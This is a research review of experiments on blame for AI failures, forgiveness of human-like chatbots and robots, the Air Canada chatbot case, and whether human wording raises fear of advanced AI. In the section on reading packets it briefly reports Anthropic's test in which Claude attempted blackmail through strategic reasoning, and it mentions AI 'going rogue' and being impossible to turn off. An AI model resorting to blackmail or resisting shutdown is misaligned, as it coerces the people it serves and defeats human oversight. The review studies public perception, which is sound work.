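The stories with a developer are the most relevant to whether blaming an AI spares its maker. Participants blamed the developer more than anyone else when it had failed to test the system properly, even though the AI had chosen to commit the crime and carried it out. Adding the developer did not significantly change the AI's blame, but Brown's fell from 50 to 36. This drop is surprising because the new story made Brown look worse by having him leave the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. However, the comparison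 is between separate experiments with different participants, and the drop was only just significant (p = .044).

Carro and Lagnado tested the effect of who chose the crime, not the effect of wording. The story in which the AI chose the method says that it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. Removing those phrases would also remove the information that Brown had not asked for a crime. The AI is the grammatical subject of the sentences about the hacking whether or not Brown ordered it, yet the blame it received differed by about 30 points. Who chose the crime seems to matter far more than the small differences in grammar that Petersen and Almor tested.

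The first four stories also gave participants no developer to blame, so some of the 78 points the AI received might have reflected anger at whoever built it. However, the AI's blame did not fall significantly when participants could blame a developer too.

### When one AI's misconduct affects others

Misconduct by one AI system can also change what people think of other AI systems. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), participants read a story about a workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues suffer. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and does its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

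The misconduct raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. But it also raised the rating for human assistants in general, from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment with 684 people, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. Misconduct by the AI version of Ezal raised the immorality rating for AIs in general from 2.51 after the ordinary story to 3.61, while misconduct by the human version hardly changed the rating for humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. This difference is the "double standard" of the title. People still rated humans as more immoral than AIs, whether or not Ezal misbehaved. One explanation for the difference is that people know humans vary a lot but think AIs are much alike.

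Manoli and colleagues measured expectations of immoral behaviour, not blame for a particular harm, and they did not vary how human the wording was. Their results still suggest another way a company could escape some of the consequences of its failure, even if nobody thinks the chatbot deserves blame. If readers conclude from one company's badly tested chatbot that "AI can't be trusted", competitors with better testing may lose customers too, and the company that caused the harm would bear less of the lost business.

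### The policy argument

A Brookings commentary applies the accountability argument to laws and government contracts. It accepts that human terms may be harmless in everyday conversation, but warns that the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a rule blurs the difference between software that produces an output and an official or company that chooses to act on it. People choose the training data, the objective, the score at which an application fails, and the setting where the software runs. A law that mentions only the AI's decision leaves it unclear who must test those choices and who is liable for them.

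Brookings proposes that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software, and reserve "decide" for when a person or institution acts with legal or material effect. It also proposes that laws name everyone involved. For example, a statute could replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement that a named contractor uses a face-matching program, trained by a named developer, with defined thresholds.

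This proposal would be a good idea even if experiments showed that readers assign blame in the same way whether a system is said to "decide" or "score". A law has to specify who owes which duty, and "the AI" cannot carry out a duty or pay a fine. Most of the benefit, though, comes from naming the responsible parties rather than from avoiding human terms. If a statute said that a system "decides" on loan applications and that the bank is liable for every decision, it would be clear who had to pay. The vaguer wording "the system scores applications" avoids human terms but does not identify who is responsible.

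Freire and colleagues suggest that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Whether this works depends on who is judging and what else they know.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Air Canada seems to have tried something close to shifting blame onto its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had used the chatbot after a grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week of booking the first. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

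Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own ...", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary, not a quotation from the airline.

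The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show, and the tribunal found, that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that reasonable reliance on the information had caused a loss. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

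The decision uses agent wording in its second paragraph, which says the chatbot "suggested" Moffatt could apply for the fare later, but the tribunal still held the airline liable. Presenting the chatbot as more human would not have helped Air Canada either, since companies are often held responsible for what their employees tell customers.

The case is weak evidence about larger disputes, though. One tribunal member decided it from written submissions, and Air Canada did not provide the contract terms it wanted to rely on or any information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release, so it may have been a much simpler program than a modern language model.

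### Whether blame is a fixed amount

The fear that blaming an AI spares its maker makes most sense if there is a fixed amount of blame to share. Some researchers build this assumption into their experiments by asking participants to divide 100% of the fault among the parties or to rank them, although Hou and colleagues found that wording had little effect on participants' rankings.

When participants could rate each party separately, they often blamed several at once. In the "Dr. A.I." experiment, the average ratings for the company, the AI and the patients add up to more than 160 out of a possible 300. In Carro and Lagnado's story about the untested system, participants gave both the AI and its developer high ratings. People can blame both, much as they can think that a dog bit someone and that its owner should have kept it on a lead.

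Some evidence points towards a trade-off between blaming the AI and holding people accountable. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, who found that attributing a mind to an AI increased blame for the AI and reduced the accountability of the human involved. Other findings suggest that people look for a human to blame. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 people stories about a harmful decision. Participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a person or a corporation for the same decision.

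In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked more directly who would otherwise get the AI's share of the blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as a kidnapping faked with a cloned voice. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer (the company that offers the system to users). About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

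When the law ruled out blaming the AI, some of the blame moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI. This suggests that blaming the AI does not take blame only from the company. The range is wide because the researchers calculated the movement in several ways. They did not vary the wording of the cases, so the experiment does not show how blame shifts when a writer avoids describing the AI as responsible.

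These results complicate the advice to stop describing AI systems as agents. Readers who no longer blame the chatbot may blame the company that released it, but they may also blame the person who typed the request or the person who was harmed. In some American states, blaming the victim could leave them with no compensation, because courts there deny it to anyone a jury finds even slightly at fault.

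## Whether people forgive a human-like system more readily

People may keep using an AI system that they blame for a mistake, or stop using it when they blame its maker, depending partly on whether they forgive the system. Some researchers think that giving a system a name or a face helps bring users back, while others have found that it can make angry customers angrier.

### How researchers measure forgiveness

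Most experiments measure trust, anger or willingness to use the system again, and one may not predict the others. In *Who's Sorry Now*, an experiment on chatbot apologies, one participant wrote about a chatbot that had invented a citation, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake". The same person still expected to stop using it, because it would probably make another mistake.

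An experiment that measures trust only once after a failure cannot distinguish recovery from a smaller initial fall, which researchers call trust resilience. Suppose a traveller's trust in a booking assistant falls from 80 to 50 out of 100 when it cancels the wrong flight, then rises to 65 after an apology. The traveller has regained half of the lost trust. Someone whose trust falls from 80 to 65 and stays there ends at the same level without having regained any.

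More forgiveness isn't always better. If the assistant will keep cancelling the wrong flights, travellers are right to stop trusting it. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* argues that a human-like appearance gives no information about how reliable a system is. If a face makes users forgive a system more readily, they do so for a reason unrelated to whether it will fail again.

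### Excused like a person, or held to a higher standard

One prediction is that people excuse the failures of a human-like system more readily, making the same allowances for it as they would for a tired or distracted colleague. The rival prediction is that people expect more of a human-like system. They would expect a system named "Maya" to understand them and take the initiative, so they would be more disappointed when it failed than if a nameless form had failed.

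Both predictions assume that the system seems human, so evidence that it does favours neither. George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust your brain knows it* describes research in which people reacted to a sociable robot's mistakes with something like a sense of social betrayal. That fits the disappointment prediction, but people also forgive friends who let them down, so evidence that a system's failures feel personal doesn't favour either prediction.

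The excuse prediction depends on people being more lenient with humans than with machines. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*, Shill, Hakim and Dey (2024) had 94 people ask ten easy questions of a person and of NAO, a small humanoid robot. Both deliberately gave some wrong answers and apologised for them. Afterwards, 54.8% of participants said they were less forgiving of robots than of humans, and 25.8% said they were more forgiving. Despite its human shape and apologies, NAO evidently did not receive the same tolerance as a person, at least by participants' own account.

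### Failing advisers and a car called Iris

The best-known support for the excuse prediction comes from *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, participants received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Their trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, especially under greater uncertainty. But the differences between advisers largely disappeared when the researchers added human-like attempts to repair trust, so how a system responds to its errors may matter more than how human it looks.

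Newer work casts doubt on this resilience. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tested the idea again with a vocabulary task. Sixty participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and then made a final choice. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. The sample was small and the task was new, so the study does not refute the 2016 result, but it suggests that the result depends on the setting.

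*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), which tested trust in a self-driving car called Iris, also measured blame after a crash. Some of the 100 participants used Iris, some used the same car without the name, gender and voice, and some drove an ordinary car. Near the end of the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. People blamed Iris less than they blamed the nameless self-driving car, by a little under half a standard deviation (p = .03). They blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one.

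Iris did nothing wrong in the crash, which the researchers had made virtually unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. The result therefore doesn't show that people forgive human-like machines, though writers sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. Waytz and colleagues explain that when two parties could be responsible, people tend to blame the one that seems less competent, and Iris seemed more competent than the nameless car. That explanation gives no obvious reason to expect people to blame Iris less for a crash it causes itself. The blame score also combined ratings of the car, its designers and its manufacturer, so it cannot show whether any blame moved between them.

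### Customers who are already angry

*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence for the disappointment prediction. The researchers first examined 461,689 conversations between a telecommunications company's customers and its chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. Every customer met the same chatbot, so the researchers counted how often each customer used its name, as a sign of treating it like a person. Among customers who used angry words, those who used the name more gave lower satisfaction ratings. Among customers who showed no anger, using the name more made no detectable difference. But customers rated only 7.5% of the conversations, and an angry person may use a name sarcastically, so the four experiments that followed are more informative.

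In one experiment, 197 people imagined that they had received a broken camera just before a trip. To make half of them angry, the researchers added delays, time on hold and transfers between staff to the story. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had an avatar and used the word "I". Neither chatbot solved the problem, and both ended by promising that a member of staff would get in touch. Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain chatbot 2.58. Calmer participants rated Jamie slightly higher (3.44 against 3.16), but that difference could easily be chance. In a parallel experiment, sad participants preferred Jamie, by 2.53 stars to 1.90, so the problem is anger rather than bad moods in general.

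Another experiment separated Jamie's avatar from its name and use of "I". Angry participants rated the company 5.06 out of seven after using the plain chatbot and 4.28 after using Jamie. Without the avatar, the rating was 4.69, which did not differ significantly from either. When the chatbot fully answered the customer's questions, its human-likeness made no detectable difference.

Participants also expected more of Jamie before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 out of seven) but judged the two chatbots about equally effective afterwards. In the last experiment, the gap in company ratings disappeared among participants who first read a warning that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they should not get their hopes too high. The warning raised the company's rating with Jamie from 3.90 to 4.32 and lowered its rating with the plain chatbot from 4.63 to 4.25, so about half of the change in the gap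 came from the lower rating with the plain chatbot. Raised expectations are probably part of the explanation, but a direct test of whether they did more damage among angry customers than calm ones was inconclusive.

These participants were angry before they used the chatbot, and mostly at the company. Someone angry at an AI system for deleting a file may react differently. The experimental chatbots were also simple scripts with drop-down menus. Crolic and colleagues expected human-likeness to matter less as chatbots became able to meet the expectations it creates. Today's chatbots can solve many more problems than Jamie could, so the effect may already be smaller.

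### A robot described as a colleague

*Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) changed only the description of a robot, whereas in the experiments on Iris and Jamie the human-like features were part of the system. Participants worked with an industrial robot on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot indicated each move, and the participant carried it out and checked it against a printed solution. Written instructions introduced the robot to one group as a colleague named Paul with human-like characteristics, and to the other as a tool, model PR-5, with technical specifications.

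In Roesler's study, the robot completed a faultless round, then indicated a wrong move, and participants had to press an emergency button. Average trust fell from 84.75 to 64.31 out of 100. Roesler found no detectable effect of how the robot was described on trust before the failure or on how far trust fell.

Only 51 people took part, fewer than Roesler had planned. Judging by the reported statistics, an experiment this small would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between Paul and PR-5 only if the difference were about 18 points, nearly as large as the whole fall.

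The description may also have failed to make Paul seem more human. Participants rated Paul and PR-5 as about equally human-like (p = .732), perhaps because they could see the machine in front of them. The experiment therefore shows little about the effect of a description that does make a robot seem more human. Roesler had also expected people to forgive an understandable mistake more readily than an obvious breach of the rules, particularly when Paul made it. The type of mistake had no detectable effect on trust, but participants did not find one type easier to understand than the other, so the experiment did not test this prediction well either.

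The two groups did differ on one question. People who had read about Paul found the robot's workings clearer than those who had read about PR-5 (3.02 against 2.59 on a four-point scale, p = .011), although the two robots worked identically. This was one of a dozen tests on the same questionnaire, so it may be a chance result. If the difference is real, calling a robot a colleague could make people think they understand it better than they do. After a failure, that might matter more than a small difference in trust.

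### Apologies, explanations and taking the blame

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists the parts of an apology that a system can make after it fails, including accepting responsibility, explaining what happened, expressing regret, promising to change and offering to put things right. The paper also reviews research on apologies, which shows mixed effects. In one case, apologies made a machine likeable again but did much less to restore its perceived intelligence. In an experiment by Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, an AI agent rebuilt trust most effectively when its apology combined emotion with information.

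*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) tested how such responses interact with human-likeness. The researchers asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. The doctor's advice conflicted with what the participants already knew, and their average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of seven. Participants then saw the conversation again, this time with the AI doctor trying to repair trust. It blamed either its own retrieval of inaccurate information or the user for not providing enough information, then offered either factual advice or warm reassurance. Half of the participants saw a human-like doctor on the screen, and the others saw a standard ChatGPT window.

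Average trust rose to 3.88, so participants regained about a third of what they had lost. It was higher with the human-like doctor than with the plain window (4.03 against 3.72), but the size of the gap depended on what the AI doctor said:

| Trust after the repair, out of seven | Plain window | Human-like doctor |
|---|---|---|
| **It blames itself** | 3.96 | 4.01 |
| **It blames the user** | 3.49 | 4.06 |
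| **It gives factual advice** | 3.73 | 3.81 |
| **It gives warm reassurance** | 3.72 | 4.26 |

Chen, Luo and Yin conclude that a human-like doctor repairs trust better by blaming something else, but the difference between 4.01 and 4.06 is far too small to support that conclusion. The clearer result is that the plain chatbot lost trust by blaming the user and the human-like one did not. Similarly, warmth helped only when combined with a human-like appearance.

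This form of forgiveness is worrying. The average was highest, at 4.38, when a human-like doctor blamed the user and then comforted them, and lowest, at 3.36, when a plain window blamed the user and gave only information, although both had made the same mistake. A company that designed its chatbot purely to win back trust could conclude from this that the chatbot should blame customers and then comfort them.

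The finding may not hold elsewhere. According to *Who's Sorry Now*, an earlier experiment by Kim and Song found the reverse, with human-like agents restoring trust better when they took the blame and machine-like agents when they blamed something else. Every participant in the AI-doctor experiment also saw some attempt at repair, so part of the recovery might have happened without one.

How well an apology works may also depend on whether people think the machine can feel sorry. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 400 Americans check boxes that a robot picked in a virtual warehouse. In four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten, then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. Before the task, participants rated the robot's capacity for experience, such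 as emotion, and for agency, such as planning.

Esterwood and Robert found that apologies worked better among people who attributed more experience to the robot, while attributing agency made no detectable difference. They reach the same conclusion about denials, but the evidence is weaker because people who attributed more experience to the robot also tended to keep more trust when it stayed silent, and the pattern for denials did not differ significantly from the pattern for silence (p = .147). The researchers measured these beliefs but did not try to change them, so people who see feelings in robots may just be more forgiving in general.

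People can appreciate a warm apology from a chatbot without believing the chatbot has a mind. In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 participants compared pairs of chatbot apologies that were rote (a bare "I'm sorry"), explanatory (giving a cause) or empathic (acknowledging the harm to the user). Participants who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology.

Overall, participants preferred apologies that explained the error. They preferred empathy when a chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who said she liked problem-solving, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, was an excuse. They had no clear preference when the error was an invented citation. All the apologies came with a successful correction, and participants chose the one they liked better without reporting how much trust it restored, so the apologies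 they preferred may not have been effective.

### How severity limits recovery

The same participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each mistake would make them angry and that they would not use the chatbot again. The researchers averaged the two answers into a severity score, which was 3.69 for the hallucination, 3.27 for the biased career advice and 3.43 for a factual error about a reservation time. These scores did not differ significantly (p = .083), and all were below the middle of the scale.

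On a separate question, however, participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the factual error than after the hallucination or the biased advice. This may be because a mix-up over time zones has an obvious cause, while an invented citation suggests that anything else the chatbot outputs might be invented too. But the researchers used only one example of each kind of mistake, and an invented medical reference or a missed flight might have produced a different order.

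Describing an AI as competent before it makes an error can make people more forgiving if the error is small. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports a University at Buffalo experiment in which more than 300 working adults read about using AI for decisions at work. Some read that the AI was highly competent, and others read a neutral description. They then learned that it had made no errors, minor errors or major ones. People tended to forgive minor errors, especially if they had read that the AI was competent. After a major error, trust fell sharply whichever description they had read.

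The result for minor errors fits poorly with the disappointment prediction, since praising the AI should have raised expectations and made any error worse. People may treat a small mistake by a capable system as a lapse, but find it harder to excuse a large one, or a chatbot like Jamie that never solves their problem. The Buffalo experiment also does not show that human terms would have the same effect, because a system can be described as competent without seeming human, as when a company calls a thermometer highly accurate.

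### Design, wording and the missing experiment

Almost all of this evidence concerns design:

| Study | What varied | Design or wording | Result for the more human-like version |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Visser and colleagues | Computer, avatar or human adviser | Design | Trust held up better as advice got worse |
| Hapsari and colleagues | Four advisers, from computer to human | Design | Little evidence that trust held up better |
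| Waytz and colleagues | Name, gender and voice of a car | Design | Less blame for another driver's mistake |
| Crolic and colleagues | Name, "I" and avatar of a chatbot | Design | Lower ratings from angry customers |
| Chen, Luo and Yin | Human-like doctor or plain window | Design | Slightly more trust after a repair |
| Roesler | Written description of a robot | Wording, before the failure | No detectable difference in trust |

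Of the six experiments, only Roesler's tested wording, and that wording described the robot rather than its mistake. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people forgive a system more readily when a writer merely describes its failure in human terms. A researcher could test this by showing all participants the same wrong move, then telling some that "Paul got confused" and others that "the program selected the wrong peg". The researcher would measure trust before the failure, after the description and after a correction.

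Whether people forgive the system more readily would probably depend on which human term the writer used. In a simulated military mission in *Trust violations due to error or choice* (Kox and Hennekens, 2025), a virtual human or a robot led the participant into danger. It then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired participants' views of its ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired only their view of its ability. The results were similar for the virtual human and the robot.

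The two explanations described different events, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of wording. Still, readers may infer an honest error if told that an AI system "got confused" and a choice if told that it "decided" to take a risk. Both phrases describe the system in human terms, but the first could make readers more forgiving and the second less.

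## Whether human terms make people more worried about advanced AI

Someone who reads that an AI system "decided" to take a risk may wonder what a more powerful system would decide. Freire and colleagues suggest that human terms can make speculative AI minds feel vivid and add to misplaced fears, though they say this still needs testing. Others, such as the OpenAI researcher Roon, think a vivid picture of AI agents could help prepare people for the future.

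In the most direct test, Hou and colleagues measured people's views of AI before and after having them read several pages about it.

### Five reading packets

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded people who had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI, and people who correctly answered fewer than seven of nine questions about the reading, which left 815 of the 900 responses.

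Each participant read one of four packets, each containing seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published texts. Two packets were about language models and two were about recommendation systems. The two packets on each topic used the same excerpts, but one was written in human terms and the other in plain terms. For example, the human version of a magazine article states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

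A fifth packet contained explicit warnings: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail test.

The blackmail story appears only in the warning packet. The researchers kept Anthropic's wording, in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the executive" and such behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". No group read a plain version of the story, so the experiment compares human and plain descriptions only of how AI works. It cannot show whether a failure sounds more frightening when described in human terms.

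Some of the edits also changed the information readers received. In the human version of the language-model packet, a team at OpenAI is trying to stop a hypothetical superintelligence "from going rogue", while in the plain version the team is looking for ways to ensure "predictable and reliable outcomes" from very advanced models. The plain version leaves out a danger as well as a human term, so if readers of the human version had become more worried, the danger might have been the reason rather than the wording.

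### How the researchers measured a change of view

Participants answered questions on five topics before and after reading: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. From the answers, the researchers calculated 13 outcomes. For each outcome, they compared how much the two groups had changed:

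effect of human terms = (average after − average before, human version) − (average after − average before, plain version)

The table shows the changes on three of the outcomes, each measured on a five-point scale. Higher scores mean more worry about losing control, more confidence in safety testing and a more positive view of AI's effect on society.

| Packet | Readers | Loss of control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
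|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language models, human terms** | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| **Language models, plain terms** | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| **Recommendation systems, human terms** | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| **Recommendation systems, plain terms** | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| **Explicit warnings** | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Worry about losing control seems to fall in every group, even among people who had just read that AI might escape human control. This is probably because the questions changed. Before reading, participants said whether they agreed with fairly mild statements, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The fall within any one group is therefore little evidence that people became less worried, but the groups can still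 be compared because they all answered the same questions.

For language models, the effect of human terms on worry about losing control was −0.29 − (−0.41), or +0.12 points. Hou and colleagues judged such differences with Bayes factors. They represented the effects they considered plausible with a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point, or one eighth of the scale's width.

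The published p-value implies that the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.08. If wording makes no difference, results should follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the height of that curve at 0.12 is about 1.62. If wording does make a difference, results should be more spread out, with a standard deviation of √(0.08² + 0.5²), or about 0.51. The height of this wider curve at 0.12 is about 0.77. The Bayes factor for no effect is the ratio of the two heights:

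1.62 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 2.1

Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 1.94, which means their result is about twice as probable if wording has no effect as it is if wording has an effect of the size they had in mind. They treat any value between one third and 3 as inconclusive, so this result doesn't settle whether human terms make people more worried about advanced AI.

### What changed and what did not

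None of the 13 outcomes in Hou and colleagues' study reached the threshold for evidence that human terms have an effect. When the data for language models and recommendation systems were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. It was inconclusive (1.78) on whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six. For recommendation systems alone, it favoured no effect on ten and was inconclusive on three.

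This is good evidence against a large immediate effect but weaker evidence against a small one. When the effect size assumed to be plausible was halved, the data still favoured no effect by a factor of 3 or more for only two outcomes for language models and three for recommendation systems. Results for the other outcomes became inconclusive, although none favoured an effect.

Loss of control matters most here, and the result for language models was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.94. Human terms raised worry by an average of 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, of about −0.03 to +0.28. They could therefore have raised worry by a quarter of a point or had no effect. The combined result favors no effect, with a Bayes factor of 7.14, but it averages the rise for language models with a smaller fall (−0.06) for recommendation systems, which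 few people fear losing control of.

The warning packet clearly changed two outcomes. Its readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and lost confidence in safety testing (37). The first result is especially convincing because participants answered the same question both times.

On loss of control, however, even the packet of explicit warnings about catastrophe produced an inconclusive result, with a Bayes factor of 1.47 in favor of no change. The researchers' own check therefore did not show that their questions could detect a change in this kind of worry, so a failure to find an effect of verbs is only weak evidence that verbs have no effect on it.

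That check may have hidden a real change because it compared the warning group's answers with its own earlier answers to milder questions. But comparisons with the other groups, which Hou and colleagues do not report, suggest that the questions can detect a difference between texts. Worry fell by 0.14 points among readers of the warnings and by about 0.72 among readers of the recommendation packets. This gap of almost 0.6 points is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between readers of the warnings and readers of the language-model packets was only about 0.2 points.

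Readers of either language-model packet also ended up more worried than readers of either recommendation packet, regardless of wording. The likely reason is that both language-model packets taught readers that nobody fully understands large language models, and one of the later questions was whether AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands.

### Responsibility rankings and readers' own words

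Participants ranked responsibility in 12 invented cases of harm, six before reading and six after. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. On average, every group ranked the user as most responsible, the developer or deployer second and the AI last, both before and after reading.

With the technologies combined, the Bayes factors for no effect of wording on the three rankings were between 6.4 and 7.3. For language models alone, the result for developers still favoured no effect (4.9), but the results for users and for the AI fell just short of the threshold. Everyone read the cases in the same wording, so the rankings test whether reading about AI in human terms affects how people judge later incidents, not whether describing an incident in human terms affects whom people blame for it.

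People who read human terms might also start using them. To test this, Hou and colleagues showed participants a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot and asked them to describe it, both before and after the reading. A language model, GPT-5.4, then counted the human terms in each description. In 100 descriptions that the researchers checked by hand, the model found 92% of the human terms they had identified.

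People who read about language models in human terms did not use more human terms themselves than people who read the plain version (the Bayes factor for no difference was 18). For recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive. Readers of the warning packet seemed to use more human terms afterwards. The Bayes factor for this was 2.67, which is inconclusive by Hou and colleagues' own standard, although they call it strong evidence.

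### An assistant that sets its own goals

Changing what people believe an AI system can do has a more consistent effect on worry than changing the verbs used to describe it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant". Some participants read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. In one example, it "decided to change their goal" from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat. Others read that Corion could not choose its own goals and stayed off until somebody switched it on.

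In the first experiment, participants who read about the autonomous Corion rated AI in general as potentially more harmful. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. In two later experiments it was about 0.24 and 0.11, calculated from the reported statistics. The largest experiment, with 1,451 people, produced the smallest effect (p = .043). None of the three experiments found that autonomy increased support for banning advanced AI.

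Descriptions of Corion's feelings had a less consistent effect. When Pauketat and colleagues described Corion only as able or unable to feel, the feeling version raised the perceived harm of AI by about a third of a standard deviation. When they also specified whether Corion was autonomous, feelings no longer made a detectable difference. One explanation is that readers who learn that a machine has feelings assume it also acts on its own, and this autonomy is what worries them. If so, saying that an AI "decided" something could alarm people more than saying that it "felt sad".

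The two versions of Corion have different abilities, so these experiments don't test the effect of wording, but they give some idea of how large it could be. If explicitly saying that an assistant chooses its own goals raises worry by 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations, a verb that only hints at this should raise it by less.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics of AI companies think that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's threat to humanity's survival, its present harms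 or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms did not consistently fall:

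| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause them (1–5)** | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| **Likelihood within ten years (1–10)** | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Impact if they occur (1–10)** | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines thought that present harms would have less impact. That result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested (adjusted p = .051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. The only result that remained significant after the correction was the rise of 0.18 points, which is the opposite of distraction. Participants in the third study rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely, regardless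 of what they had read.

The evidence is fairly strong that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about bias or misinformation. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and governments have limited budgets. The experiments therefore cannot show whether institutions that focus on extinction neglect other harms, a possibility that Freire and colleagues also leave open. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

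### Worry and willingness to act

A warning can make people more worried without making them do anything. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

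Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth.

This method gives only relative scores. Someone who found all 18 messages moving would still have had to call some the weakest, so a low score doesn't mean a message failed. The researchers also measured what people said would make them act, and people are often wrong about that. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can lower the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a message that began "AI was a good therapist" did badly and the other two were about average. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and campaigning, and they use the results to argue for a strategy of starting with everyday harms.

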